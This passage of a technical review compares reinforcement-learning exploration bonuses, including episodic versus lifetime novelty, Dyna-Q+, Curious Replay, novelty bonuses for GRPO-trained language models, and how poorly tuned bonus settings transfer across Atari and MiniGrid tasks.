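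The likely reason is that lifetime bonuses shrink during training while episodic ones are renewed in every episode. Suppose two states both have an episodic bonus of 1, but one is less familiar from earlier episodes:

| Stage of training | Lifetime bonuses | Sums | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.8 and 1.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Late | 0.008 and 0.002 | 1.008 and 1.002 | 0.008 and 0.002 |

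Late in training, the two states' sums are almost equal, so the agent has little reason to prefer the less familiar state. The product is still four times as large for that state. Giving the lifetime bonus a larger weight in the sum would help late in training, but it would also make that bonus dominate at the start.

Henaff and colleagues tracked the lifetime and episodic parts of the product of E3B and NovelD on four tasks. The lifetime part fell quickly, then more slowly. The episodic part fell while the features were still changing, rose as the agent learned to collect it, and fell again when the agent found the task reward. These measurements confirm that the two parts change at different rates, but the idea that this difference makes sums worse is still a hypothesis. The team tuned the weight of the lifetime part over values from 1 to 100,000 but did not try a weight that adapts during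 training.

The product did not always match the better single bonus. In Habitat, the product of E3B and RND explored better than the lifetime bonuses, RND and ICM, but worse than E3B alone. In Montezuma's Revenge, which never changes, RND did well and E3B poorly, and the product nearly matched RND. Each result comes from only three runs.

These two environments fit the account, but nobody measured how much the value of features varied in Habitat. Episodic novelty does not always fail in a fixed game. Stanton and Clune's episodic bonus matched earlier pseudo-counts in Montezuma's Revenge, although it used exact positions, which E3B did not have. Inverse-dynamics features do not explain E3B's poor result, because Henaff and colleagues also tried features from a random network, and these worked better.

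Yuan and colleagues and *CIG* reported less favourable results for products of bonuses on KeyCorridor and MultiRoom tasks, so the success of products in MiniHack depends at least partly on the bonuses and tasks used.

### Never Give Up

Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, had already multiplied the two kinds of novelty, but they limited how much the lifetime part could change the result:

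b = episodic bonus × min(max(α, 1), 5)

Here α is 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which a state's RND error exceeds its running average. A state with an average error gets a factor of 1, one that is two standard deviations above average gets 3, and the factor never exceeds 5. Familiar states also get 1, so they keep their full episodic bonus however often the agent has seen them. In the corridor example, the agent could earn up to five times as much in a new corridor as in a familiar one, but this difference would disappear as the new corridor became familiar.

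For the episodic part, Badia and colleagues train features with an inverse dynamics model and store them in a memory that they clear after each episode. They estimate a visit count by adding up the new state's similarity to its nearest neighbours in the memory, and the bonus is roughly 1 divided by the square root of that count. Only near-duplicates lower the bonus much, because an identical state adds 1 to the count, while one at a typical neighbour's distance adds 0.001 and one at a tenth of that distance adds 0.09.

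Because this bonus never disappears, it could permanently distract the agent from its task. Badia and colleagues avoid this by training one network to follow several policies, each with a different bonus weight β. One policy has β = 0 and pursues only the task reward, so the designer can use it after training. The policies share what they learn, and those with a larger β keep exploring.

The agent doubled its base algorithm's performance in all the hard-to-explore Atari games. It averaged 8,400 points in Pitfall and was the first to score above zero there without demonstrations or hand-made features. But Atari games have fixed layouts, so these scores are weak evidence about changing environments. It is also unclear from the scores how much of the improvement came from the lifetime factor, because the episodic bonus and the family of policies were new too.

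In MiniHack, Henaff and colleagues multiplied the episodic part by NovelD's lifetime bonus. This combination worked better than no bonus but considerably worse than the combinations with E3B. They suggest, but didn't test, that one feature with a large scale can dominate the distances between states, whereas E3B adjusts for the scale of each feature.

### Does lifetime novelty add anything?

Wang et al. tested every combination of episodic and lifetime bonuses from earlier methods in MiniGrid. They found that episodic bonuses were sufficient and that lifetime bonuses were nearly useless on their own, which they attribute to inaccurate measurement of lifetime novelty.

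Inaccuracy can't explain the failure in the lava rooms, because the lifetime bonus there used exact counts of the agent's visits to each position. Those counts didn't help in a new map. A lifetime bonus can work in generated environments when it counts something that stays useful, as the bonus based on message counts did. Both explanations could still be right, since RND's error may measure novelty poorly and also measure the wrong thing.

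The MiniGrid results also don't rule out better combinations, since multiplying E3B by RND improved on E3B in MiniHack. But a combination that helps on MiniHack's more varied tasks may help little in MiniGrid.

### Prompts as contexts in language-model training

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, for example to solve math problems. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the reward is usually zero until the answer is complete. One can then treat each prompt as a context and each answer as an episode.

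Novelty within a single answer means little here, because every new token lengthens the text and so creates a new state. Comparing several answers to the same prompt is more useful. The standard method GRPO already samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A bonus can measure novelty within the current group, much as an episodic bonus does within an episode, or against every answer to that prompt since training began, much as a lifetime bonus does. This analogy is an interpretation that the two papers that tested such bonuses do not make.

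In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) tested both. They found that reinforcement learning made models' answers less varied, even on questions the models had not yet solved. With the same number of samples, a trained model eventually solved fewer training questions than the original model. There are too many possible texts to count whole answers, so they counted only final results, such as the number at the end of a solution. The original models produced fewer than 50 different results per question on average.

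Their training-wide bonus for a result a to question x is

b = min(1, 1/√N(x, a)) − b₀

where N(x, a) is the number of times the model has given that result to that question. With b₀ = 0.5, a result earns a positive bonus until its fourth appearance and a penalty afterwards. For easier questions they set b₀ = 1, so a result could earn a penalty but never a positive bonus. Without b₀, the bonus improved training but did not reliably improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that it encouraged the model to revisit wrong answers, although checking an answer once is enough to know that it is wrong.

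Their batch version ignores earlier training and penalises each answer by the fraction of the group made up of other answers with the same result. If five of eight answers give the same result, each of the five receives a penalty of 4/8, and an answer with a unique result receives none.

The table shows test results at the end of training, averaged over three runs. The first number is the success rate with one attempt (pass@1), and the second is the share of questions answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32).

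| Model and training questions | No bonus | Training-wide bonus | Batch penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, easier | 0.215 / 0.395 | 0.228 / 0.417 | 0.238 / 0.426 |
| Llama, harder | 0.196 / 0.362 | 0.242 / 0.393 | 0.227 / 0.410 |
| Qwen, easier | 0.381 / 0.593 | 0.391 / 0.578 | 0.382 / 0.610 |
| Qwen, harder | 0.399 / 0.580 | 0.419 / 0.589 | 0.412 / 0.594 |

The batch penalty gave the best result with 32 attempts (pass@32) in all four cases, and the training-wide bonus gave the best result with a single attempt in three of the four. Several of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The batch penalty's advantage also holds mainly at the end of training. When each method is measured at its best point during training, the training-wide bonus had the higher pass@32 in three of the four cases.

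Song and colleagues point out that each method can fail. A model with the training-wide bonus could fill a whole group with the same rare answer. A model with the batch penalty could give the same set of eight distinct answers every time it sees a question, without ever trying a ninth. The second failure resembles that of the agent in the corridors, which earns the full episodic bonus on every crossing without trying a new corridor.

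The training-wide bonus keeps a separate count for each question, so an answer that is common for one question doesn't become less attractive for another. The position counts in the lava rooms, by contrast, mixed all the maps together. Separate counts for each map might have kept the lifetime bonus useful with ten maps, but not with an unlimited number, because a map's counts can help only if the agent sees that map again.

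In a maze, exploration is only a means of finding a good policy, but developers of language models may want varied answers even after training, because a user or program can sample many and keep one that passes a test. This is a reason to reward novelty within a group of sampled answers, whether or not it helps the model learn.

In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) used a bonus with almost the same formula as E3B, which they cited as a precedent. They compared the language model's internal representations, averaged over all the tokens of each answer, rather than the final results. The matrix that records these averages starts afresh for each training batch, so the bonus measures novelty only against other answers to the same prompt in that batch. The matrix includes the answer being scored, which keeps the bonus between 0 and 1. If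 five answers had identical representations unlike all the others, each would earn about 0.2, while a completely different answer would earn about 1.

They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on mathematical problems. Ordinary GRPO training made the model better than the original when it had a few attempts at each problem, but worse when it had many. Adding the bonus prevented this decline, but slightly worsened results with few attempts. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model trained with the bonus did as well with 80 attempts as the GRPO model did with 256. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, but the model trained with the bonus also beat the GRPO model with many attempts on two larger sets of problems.

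In a separate test without further training, Tuyls and colleagues used the bonus to select varied answers from a large pool. This generally helped strong models but sometimes hurt weak ones. It also failed when they made the sampling much more random, probably because incoherent answers look novel without being more likely to be correct. Novelty bonuses have a similar weakness in noisy environments.

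*Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) measures novelty against a model's previous policy, encouraging the model to depart from that policy while staying close to a fixed reference model. On two sets of mathematical problems, this kept the model's choices more varied throughout training than GRPO alone. Because the previous policy changes with each update, a model could in principle return to answers it had abandoned and still count as exploring.

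## Environments that change during an agent's training

An environment can also change once, permanently, partway through training. For example, a locked door may open or a path may collapse. Most of what the agent has learned is still correct, but it has to find out which part is now wrong. This differs from training with a new layout in every episode, where knowledge of one particular map soon loses its value.

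### A door that opens after 10,000 visits

Suppose an agent has trained for a million steps on one map and has spent 1% of them in front of a locked door. The visit count there is 10,000, so a count bonus of 1/√N gives 0.01. If the door opens, the bonus stays at 0.01 because it depends only on the visit count. The squares behind the door would each give a bonus of 1, but the agent's value estimates can't reflect that until it has walked through.

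A count bonus works as usual once the agent is back at the door, but the agent gets back there only by chance. Suppose it takes a random one of four actions on 10% of its steps, and the door is five steps off its usual route. The chance of taking five particular exploratory actions in a row is 0.025⁵, or about one in 100 million.

An agent notices that a path has closed much more easily if it uses the path regularly, because its next attempt to take it fails. The hardest changes to detect are improvements in places the agent has stopped visiting.

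An episodic bonus sends the agent back to the door, but on a map of 100 squares it also rewards visiting the other 99. The agent therefore searches the whole map again in every episode, whether or not anything has changed.

### Sutton's bonus for untested actions

Sutton's Dyna-Q+ agent receives a bonus that depends on time instead of visits. It extends Dyna-Q, which learns a table of action values and a model that records the last observed result of each action. Between real steps, Dyna-Q replays simulated steps from this model and updates its action values as if they had really happened. Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus to the reward in these simulated steps:

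simulated reward = r + κ√τ

Here τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that state, and κ is a small constant. The longer an action has gone untested, the more likely the model is out of date.

Sutton tested both agents in two small mazes:

- **Blocking maze:** A short path led around the right side of a barrier. After 1,000 steps the path closed, and a longer one opened on the left. Both agents earned nothing for a while as they wandered behind the barrier, but both eventually found the new path.
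- **Shortcut maze:** The best path led around the left side. After 3,000 steps a shorter path opened on the right, while the old one remained open. Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. Dyna-Q never did, although the test continued for another 3,000 steps.

More planning would not have helped Dyna-Q in the shortcut maze. Its model still contained a wall where the shortcut had opened, so planning with that model only reinforced the old path.

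Adding the bonus during planning lets the updates carry it backwards along a route, so an untested action ten steps away can raise the value of the first step towards it. If the agent adds κ√τ only when choosing its next action, it considers just the untested actions in its current position. Weatherwax (2005) tried this version in the shortcut maze, and it didn't explore enough to find the new path.

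### Counts that decay

A designer can also make a count bonus respond to time by letting old visits fade. At every step, each count is multiplied by a decay factor ρ slightly below 1, and the state the agent visits gains 1. If the agent visits a state on a fraction p of its steps, the average count stops changing when the loss equals the gain:

n = ρn + p, so n = p/(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.9999 and p = 0.01, the count settles near 100 instead of growing forever, and the bonus near 0.10. Even if the agent never leaves a state, that state's count can't exceed 1/(1 − ρ) = 10,000, so the bonus never falls below 0.01.

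The table shows what the agent would earn if it returned to the door after some time away. It uses κ = 0.001 for Sutton's bonus and includes the current visit in both counts.

| Steps since last visit | Ordinary count | Decaying count | κ√τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The bonus from a decaying count never exceeds 1, the value for a state the agent has never seen. Sutton's bonus keeps growing, so it will eventually outweigh any fixed loss of reward from going back to check.

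### How often to check

Checking for changes takes time away from the task. Suppose a trip to the door costs the agent 0.5 in lost task reward, and the agent makes one every T steps. Suppose also that the door's state changes about once in a million steps, and that each change costs the agent 0.01 per step until it notices. If changes come at random times, the agent notices them after T/2 steps on average. The expected loss per step is then

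0.5/T + 0.000001 × 0.01 × T/2

This is smallest at T = 10,000, where the agent loses as much reward by checking as by noticing late. If the agent goes back when the bonus for one untested action exceeds the reward lost on the trip, κ should be 0.005. Halving κ makes the agent wait four times as long between trips. It then loses a quarter as much reward per step to trips, but an open door goes unnoticed for an average of 20,000 steps instead of 5,000.

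If the world stops changing, every trip to check for changes is wasted. If the agent had 100 separate doors to check and lost the same amount of reward on each trip, it would give up 0.005 of task reward per step for as long as it kept the bonus. Sutton's results suggest this kind of loss. Dyna-Q+ was ahead of Dyna-Q before the shortcut opened, but its lead shrank slightly during that period, probably because it kept testing actions after finding the best path.

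The best value of κ therefore depends on how often the world changes, which a designer rarely knows. In *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, Dayan and Sejnowski derived exploration bonuses from a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty about the world and compared their approach with Sutton's in mazes with movable barriers. Such a model makes the designer's assumptions about change explicit, but the agent may still check too often or too rarely if those assumptions are wrong.

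### Prediction errors after a change

Bonuses based on prediction errors can rise again without a timer. If a familiar action has a new result, a forward model predicts that result badly, and the agent earns a larger bonus for repeating the action. Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022) used ICM's bonus this way in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*. They also trained a model to predict the task reward, so that the agent could earn a bonus for unexpected rewards.

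The main test environment was Jelly Bean World, an endless generated world with no episodes. The agent received a reward of 1 for collecting a green item and -1 for a red one. In the hardest test, the colours of the items and the background changed abruptly every 500,000 steps, alternating between the original set and a new one. PPO without a bonus could learn either version separately, but it failed when the new colours replaced the old ones. It recovered immediately when the original colours returned, so it hadn't forgotten how to collect items. With ICM's bonus, the agent adapted to both sets.

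Steinparz and colleagues also tested a single lasting change. They swapped the colours after a million steps and trained the agent for another four million. Its performance dropped, then returned to its earlier level.

The result depended on the weight β in the total reward r + βb, where r is the task reward and b is the bonus. At β = 1, the task reward was roughly 15 times as large as the bonus, and the agent did about as badly as without a bonus. Recovery was nearly identical for weights between about 6 and 19. The team had measured the sizes of both rewards in a preliminary experiment, which a designer may not be able to do before an unexpected change.

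RND, RIDE and NovelD did about as well as ICM. RIDE and NovelD need an episodic record, so Steinparz and colleagues cleared the counts for both every 2,048 steps, after each batch of experience. All four bonuses also beat plain PPO when the rewards for green and red items switched abruptly. RND's bonus depends only on what the agent sees, and the switch doesn't change how anything looks. RND's success therefore suggests that part of the benefit came from exploring more in general rather than from detecting the change, unless the reward model was also active.

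Adding randomness alone, by rewarding PPO for varying its actions, helped less than ICM did after the colour swap and didn't help after the rewards switched. Steinparz and colleagues report extremely small p-values for several of these differences, but they calculated them from many points along the same few training runs. Those points aren't independent, so the p-values overstate the certainty.

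These experiments show that a bonus can help an agent adapt to a change it has already encountered. They don't test whether the agent would find a change elsewhere, because a colour swap affects everything the agent sees. In the shortcut maze, a forward model's error would stay low until the agent happened to try the new path, so prediction error doesn't replace a bonus that grows with time.

### Old experience in the replay memory

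An agent can also see a change but fail to investigate it. In *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023) put a simulated agent in an empty arena with black walls. After 500,000 steps, a magenta ball appeared near the centre. The agent received no task reward, only the Plan2Explore bonus for reaching states where its learned models disagree.

When the ball was added later, the agent took ten times as long to start interacting with it as when the ball was there from the beginning. The agent had seen the ball for tens of thousands of steps by then, so lack of exposure wasn't the main problem. Animals, by contrast, investigate a new object sooner if they already know the place without it.

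Kauvar and colleagues traced the delay to the replay memory, from which the agent samples past steps at random to train its world model. When the agent has taken 10,000 steps since the ball appeared, those steps make up only 2% of the 510,000 in memory, so the world model learns about the ball slowly. The policy trains on sequences that the world model generates, so it can't learn what happens when the agent touches the ball until the world model can represent the ball.

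Their remedy, Curious Replay, leaves the agent's bonus unchanged and applies curiosity to the choice of memories. Each stored step has a priority, and steps with a higher priority are more likely to enter the next training batch:

priority = 10,000 × 0.7ᵛ + (L + 0.01)^0.7

Here v counts how often the agent has already trained on the step, and L is the world model's error on it. The first term starts at 10,000 and falls to about 280 after ten repetitions and 8 after twenty. The agent therefore trains intensively on new steps at first, then mainly repeats the ones its model still predicts badly.

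With Curious Replay, the agent interacted with the ball within 50,000 steps, more than six times as fast as without it. With only one of the two terms, it needed roughly four times as many steps as with both. When the ball was there from the start, Curious Replay gave no advantage, which supports the explanation that old memories had caused the delay.

Curious Replay also helped agents that learned from a task reward. In three movement tasks, Kauvar and colleagues restricted how the simulated body could move, then removed the restrictions after 500,000 steps. At 750,000 steps, the average return was 508 with Curious Replay and 121 without it.

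Deleting old memories would also make an agent focus on recent experience, but the agent would forget what it learned earlier. Kauvar and colleagues removed the ball again after 1.5 million steps. An agent whose memory they cleared at that point became much worse at predicting scenes with the ball, while the Curious Replay agent didn't. Steinparz and colleagues found a related problem with DQN, a learning algorithm that also relies on a replay memory. It recovered from abrupt reward changes when they shortened the memory and restarted random exploration at each change, but a designer usually doesn't know when a change will happen.

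### When forgetting makes old places look new

Letting old experience fade helps an agent notice change, but it can make the agent treat familiar places as new. *Remember to be Curious* (2026) examines this problem in scanned indoor spaces that don't change. It cites LingBot-World, a model that generates video in response to actions. After a full turn on the spot, the model produced an entirely different view of the scene. If a bonus depended on the errors of such a model, an agent could keep earning it by spinning around.

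The paper's method instead builds a 3D reconstruction of each space as the agent explores. It uses the reconstruction to predict each new image before it arrives, and gives the agent a bonus of 0.5 if the error exceeds a threshold and almost nothing otherwise. The reconstruction requires depth images and the camera's exact position during training, but the trained agent needs only colour images.

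The paper limited the reconstruction to the last 64 images to test how much the long memory matters. Agents then wandered locally, because places they had left earlier gave them reward again. With ICM's forward model, which keeps no record of the particular space, agents spun in place or got stuck against objects. The 64-image test is better evidence of the memory's effect, because it changes only the memory's length, while ICM differs from the reconstruction in many other ways.

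With the full reconstruction, the agent covered 56.5% of the surfaces in unfamiliar spaces after 256 steps, compared with 52.7% for the best competing method, which builds an explicit map. After 1,024 steps the two were almost equal, at 74.9% and 74.6%.

*Remember to be Curious* leaves changing scenes to future work. In principle, a lasting memory could help detect change, since an open door would no longer match the closed one in the reconstruction. But the method regularly refines its reconstruction on randomly chosen past images. Old images of the closed door could repeatedly restore the outdated version, so the doorway might keep earning a bonus long after the agent had seen it open. Stale memory also slowed Kauvar and colleagues' agent, but here it would have the opposite effect on exploration.

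### A reward that keeps changing

A count bonus makes the agent's rewards change during training even when the environment does not, because the bonus for a state shrinks with each visit. Standard learning algorithms assume a fixed reward function.

*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* illustrates the problem with rewards that differ between odd and even steps. Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 1 only on odd steps, and the right lever gives 1 only on even steps. A memoryless agent that can't tell odd steps from even ones averages 0.5 per step, whichever lever it prefers. If its input includes whether the step is odd or even, it can earn 1 on every step.

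Visit counts cause a similar problem more slowly. Suppose the agent has visited the left room 400 times and the right room 100 times. The bonus is 0.05 on the left and 0.10 on the right, so the agent learns to go right. After 300 more visits to the right room, the bonuses are equal, and the agent soon has to unlearn its preference. An agent that saw the counts could learn to prefer the less visited room.

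The paper's method, SOFE (Stationary Objectives for Exploration), therefore gives the agent the numbers that determine its bonus as an extra input. These are the visit counts for a count bonus, or the matrix C for E3B, which records the episode's earlier features. Calculating the bonus already requires these numbers, and they can be updated from the latest step alone.

SOFE relies on the hypothesis that neural networks can handle a much larger input more easily than a reward that keeps changing. The paper reports that SOFE improved count bonuses, E3B and a bonus for reaching improbable states. Its tests included procedurally generated environments. With E3B, the extra input also gives the agent information about what it has already seen in the episode, so part of the benefit could come from better memory.

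An alternative is to train one policy to explore and another to do the task. This protects the task policy from the changing bonus, but the exploring policy still has to learn from it. SOFE is also harder to apply to RND and ICM, whose bonuses change because the weights of entire neural networks change. Giving the agent all those weights as input would rarely be practical.

SOFE makes the reward rule predictable, but it gives the agent no information about whether the environment has changed. A count of 10,000 in front of the door is the same whether the door is locked or open. To make the agent go back and check, the designer would still need something like Sutton's bonus, and could give the agent, as input, the time since each action was last tried.

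## Bonuses tuned in one environment and used in others

Designers usually choose a bonus and its weight by trying several versions in one environment and keeping the best. They then often use the same settings elsewhere. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines the best reward for an agent, and this definition shows why a good result in one maze does not guarantee a good result in another.

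### The optimal reward problem

The reward an agent learns from doesn't have to be the objective by which the designer judges it. Singh and colleagues treat the two separately and start from four ingredients:

- an agent A, including its learning algorithm and its limitations
- a set R of rewards the agent could learn from
- a probability distribution P over environments
- an objective F, which scores everything the agent does in its lifetime

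To score a candidate reward, the designer draws an environment from P, lets a new agent learn there from that reward, and applies F to the resulting history h. The optimal reward has the highest average score over many such lifetimes:

r\* = the r in R that maximises E_M [ E( F(h) | A learns in M from r ) ]

where E_M is the average over environments M drawn from P.

For an exploration bonus, F could be the total task reward, and R would contain every combination r + βb that the designer is willing to try. If R includes β = 0, the best choice can't do worse than no bonus on average over P, though it may do worse in some of the environments.

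### Food, water and boxes

Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a 6 by 6 grid with barriers. Food was in one corner and water in another. The corners differed between environments but stayed the same for an agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. The objective gave one point for each step the agent was not hungry, and eating prevented hunger for only one step. Drinking earned no points, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 10% per step.

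They tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst. This was the best one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent thus loses 0.04 more per step if it is also thirsty, although thirst doesn't appear in the objective. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward penalised thirst in this way, but only a narrow range of penalties worked, and 0.04 worked best. Some other rewards made agents drink so often that they ate too little.

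In a second experiment, the agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime. The best reward favoured opening boxes even while they were empty. The agent practised opening them during the first half and ate at a nearly steady rate once food appeared, whereas the agent with the best hunger-only reward still had to learn how to get food from them.

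Unlike a novelty bonus, neither of these rewards fades with familiarity. But the same definition applies to both, and under it the best bonus depends on several things that a designer may change without retuning the bonus.

In Henaff and colleagues' lava rooms, the return on a single map was 0.99 with the lifetime bonus and 0.83 with the episodic bonus. With unlimited maps, it was 0.00 with the lifetime bonus and 0.87 with the episodic bonus. Suppose a designer expects a share q of training runs to use a single map and the rest to use unlimited maps. The average return is then 0.99q with the lifetime bonus and 0.83q + 0.87(1 − q) with the episodic bonus, so the lifetime bonus is better only if q is above about 84%.

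Singh and colleagues' agents used Q-learning, which eventually finds the best policy from the task reward alone if it keeps trying every action in every state. A bonus is useful because real agents have too little time or explore too poorly to find that policy, so an agent with different weaknesses may need a different bonus.

**The training time.** If the lifetime in the box experiment had ended after 10,000 steps, practising would have earned nothing.

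Chance can also make a tuned bonus look better than it is. Suppose a designer compares 54 equally good settings, and the average score for each has a standard error of 300 points. The highest average will typically be almost 700 points too high. Part of the tuned bonus's advantage may therefore disappear when the designer repeats the experiment, even in the same environment.

### From Montezuma's Revenge to sixty games

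Burda and colleagues used Montezuma's Revenge to find out which parts of RND mattered, then compared RND with other methods on six hard Atari games. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) describe tuning on Montezuma's Revenge as standard practice and test the tuned bonuses on 60 Atari games.

They combined every bonus with the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and trained five agents per game for 200 million frames. The bonuses were RND, ICM and two pseudo-counts, CTS and PixelCNN, each named after the model it uses to estimate the probability of each screen. For comparison, they used ε-greedy exploration, which replaces a small share of actions with random ones, and NoisyNets, which adds noise to the network's weights.

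On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both pseudo-counts averaged close to 5,000 points, far more than ε-greedy. RND did no better than the older pseudo-counts when they all used the same learning algorithm. ICM did only slightly better than the methods without a bonus.

The advantage mostly disappeared in the six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore and sparse in rewards. The bonuses did about as well as ε-greedy there, except in Gravitar, where they did significantly worse. Over all 60 games, the bonuses improved some scores and lowered others by roughly as much, and the improvements were not concentrated in the hard games. Only NoisyNets improved clearly on ε-greedy overall.

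These are some of the average scores after 50 million frames, a quarter of the full training time:

| Game | ε-greedy | CTS | RND | ICM | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,550 | 2,790 | 1,161 | 2,493 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 636 | 991 | 951 | 904 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 949 | 320 | 12,156 | 96 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 19,228 | 5,037 | 3,332 | 4,433 |
| Battle Zone | 30,960 | 16,167 | 31,271 | 32,358 | 30,607 |
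| Robotank | 62 | 5 | 62 | 61 | 64 |

CTS almost quadrupled the ε-greedy score in Seaquest, but agents using it learned hardly anything in Robotank. ICM, the weakest bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, had by far the highest average score in Private Eye, although with only five runs, one or two lucky agents could account for much of that average.

The ranking also depended on training time. After 10 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, CTS averaged 232 points and no other method reached 20. By 50 million frames, RND had overtaken CTS.

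One possible explanation is that the designers had tuned the bonuses on an unusual game. Ali Taïga and colleagues therefore retuned CTS and RND on five other games: Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q\*bert and Breakout. CTS then worked best with a weight of 0.0001 instead of 0.0005, and its advantage over ε-greedy in Seaquest rose from 120% to 140%. But neither bonus did better on easy games outside the five.

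For RND, the second search produced the same weight as the first, and the learning rate also stayed the same, so the repeat couldn't show a benefit from new settings. The matching weights do suggest that RND's weak results elsewhere have little to do with a weight that suited only Montezuma's Revenge.

The best weight can also change with the learning algorithm. Bellemare and colleagues used 0.05 for their CTS pseudo-count. Ali Taïga and colleagues included 0.05 in their search with Rainbow on Montezuma's Revenge, but the best weight was 100 times smaller. The two agents also differed in other details, so the learning algorithm may not account for the whole difference.

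Ali Taïga and colleagues extended training to a billion frames on the hard games and a set of mostly easy ones. Scores kept rising in the easier games but mostly levelled off or fell in the hard ones, and only RND improved on Montezuma's Revenge. They suggest that a bonus may collapse once the agent stops making progress. They had chosen the settings for 200 million frames and expect that tuning for a billion would give better results.

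This study tested the bonuses without other improvements from the original papers, including those that Burda and colleagues had combined with RND. Ali Taïga and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, that Rainbow may make a bonus less necessary because it replays surprising steps more often and can learn from a rare success without visiting the same place again. Bonuses can still be part of a system that does well across many games. Agent57, which combined lifetime and episodic novelty, exceeded the average human score in all 57 games of a standard Atari set, though with far more training.

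### Small design choices in MiniGrid

A bonus that suits one Atari game may not suit another, which is perhaps unsurprising because the games differ so much. Settings can also fail to carry over between MiniGrid tasks, even though these are made of the same tiles. Andres and colleagues chose their bonus weights on the easiest of five tasks, which has seven small rooms, and used those weights on all five. They then varied other parts of the design.

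One choice was whether to apply episodic novelty by dividing each bonus by √Nₑ, as RIDE does, or by giving the bonus only on the first visit to a state in an episode, as NovelD does. Nₑ is the number of times the agent has visited the state in the current episode. The table shows how many million steps the agents needed to reach the optimal return.

| Bonus | 7 larger rooms, ÷ √Nₑ | 7 larger rooms, first visit | ObstructedMaze2Dlh, ÷ √Nₑ | ObstructedMaze2Dlh, first visit |
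|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 2.77 | 1.64 | 33.17 | 45.26 |
| RND | 3.60 | 1.97 | 18.54 | 21.19 |
| RIDE | 4.00 | 1.95 | 30.88 | 32.14 |
| ICM | over 30 | 2.11 | 19.05 | 20.74 |

With all four bonuses, the first-visit rule was faster in the larger rooms but slower in the obstructed maze. Choosing a rule by testing on only one of these tasks would therefore give the slower rule for the other.

The ranking of the two rules can also depend on the target return. To reach 95% of the optimal return in the obstructed maze, RND needs 9.88 million steps with the first-visit rule and 14.07 million with division, which reverses their ranking. The ranking also reverses for ICM. With these two bonuses, the first-visit rule seems to find a good policy sooner but take longer to perfect it, though three runs per setting are too few to be sure.

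Changing the bonus weight during training also affected RIDE and RND differently. The adaptive weight made RIDE fail in the seven larger rooms, but it cut RND's training time in the seven small rooms from 3.83 to 2.02 million steps. Training several agents with different fixed weights helped RND in three tasks but slowed RIDE or made it fail in all five.

Andres and colleagues then replaced the neural networks with simpler ones. For RIDE, this cut total trainable parameters by 22% and the time to collect a batch of experience by 34%. The table again shows how many steps, in millions, it took to reach the optimal return.

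| Networks with RIDE | 7 small rooms | 10 small rooms | 7 larger rooms | KeyCorridorS3R3 | ObstructedMaze2Dlh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.49 | 2.27 | 4.01 | 6.63 | 30.88 |
| Simpler for the bonus only | 1.63 | 1.75 | over 30 | 9.44 | over 50 |
| Simpler throughout | 1.42 | over 20 | over 30 | 8.00 | over 50 |

In the seven small rooms, the simplest networks were the fastest in both senses, so a designer who tested only there would choose them. But they failed on three of the other four tasks.

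These failures were only partial when just the bonus networks were simpler, since two of the three agents still learned each task marked "over". Network size may not be the main reason for the failures. The simpler policy networks had almost as many parameters as the original, but they had no convolutional layers, which detect the same patterns across the whole view, and they didn't share features between choosing actions and estimating values. They might also have needed a different bonus weight.

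Comparing weights between papers is even harder, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the bonus. Malegaonkar and colleagues point out that NovelD's published weight multiplies the raw bonus, while E3B's multiplies a bonus already divided by its spread. If a raw bonus has a spread of 0.003, a weight of 0.03 after the division equals a weight of 10 before it. Using 0.03 without the division would make the bonus more than 300 times too weak.

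Researchers still reuse old settings for the methods they compare against. *TopoExplore* (2026), which introduces an exploration signal based on topology, is unusual in listing where its settings come from. It uses standard values for ICM without a new search, and supports one of them with a search on a single layout, where 0.5 beat 0.05. ICM may perform worse with these settings than it could with proper tuning.

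### From two rooms to six

A bonus can also stop helping when a task only gets larger. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi, 2026) compared PPO with and without ICM's bonus on MiniGrid tasks with two, three, four and six rooms. Each combination had 50 runs, and the larger tasks allowed more steps per episode.

- **Two rooms:** PPO found the goal without help, and the ICM agent ended with a slightly lower return.
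- **Three and four rooms:** The ICM agent did clearly better than plain PPO.
- **Six rooms:** The ICM agent had lost almost all of its advantage.

For these two agents, the best weight for ICM's bonus may therefore be zero with two rooms and well above zero with four. Tuning on the smallest task would have suggested removing the bonus, and tuning on the mid-sized ones would have suggested a bonus that hardly helps with six rooms.

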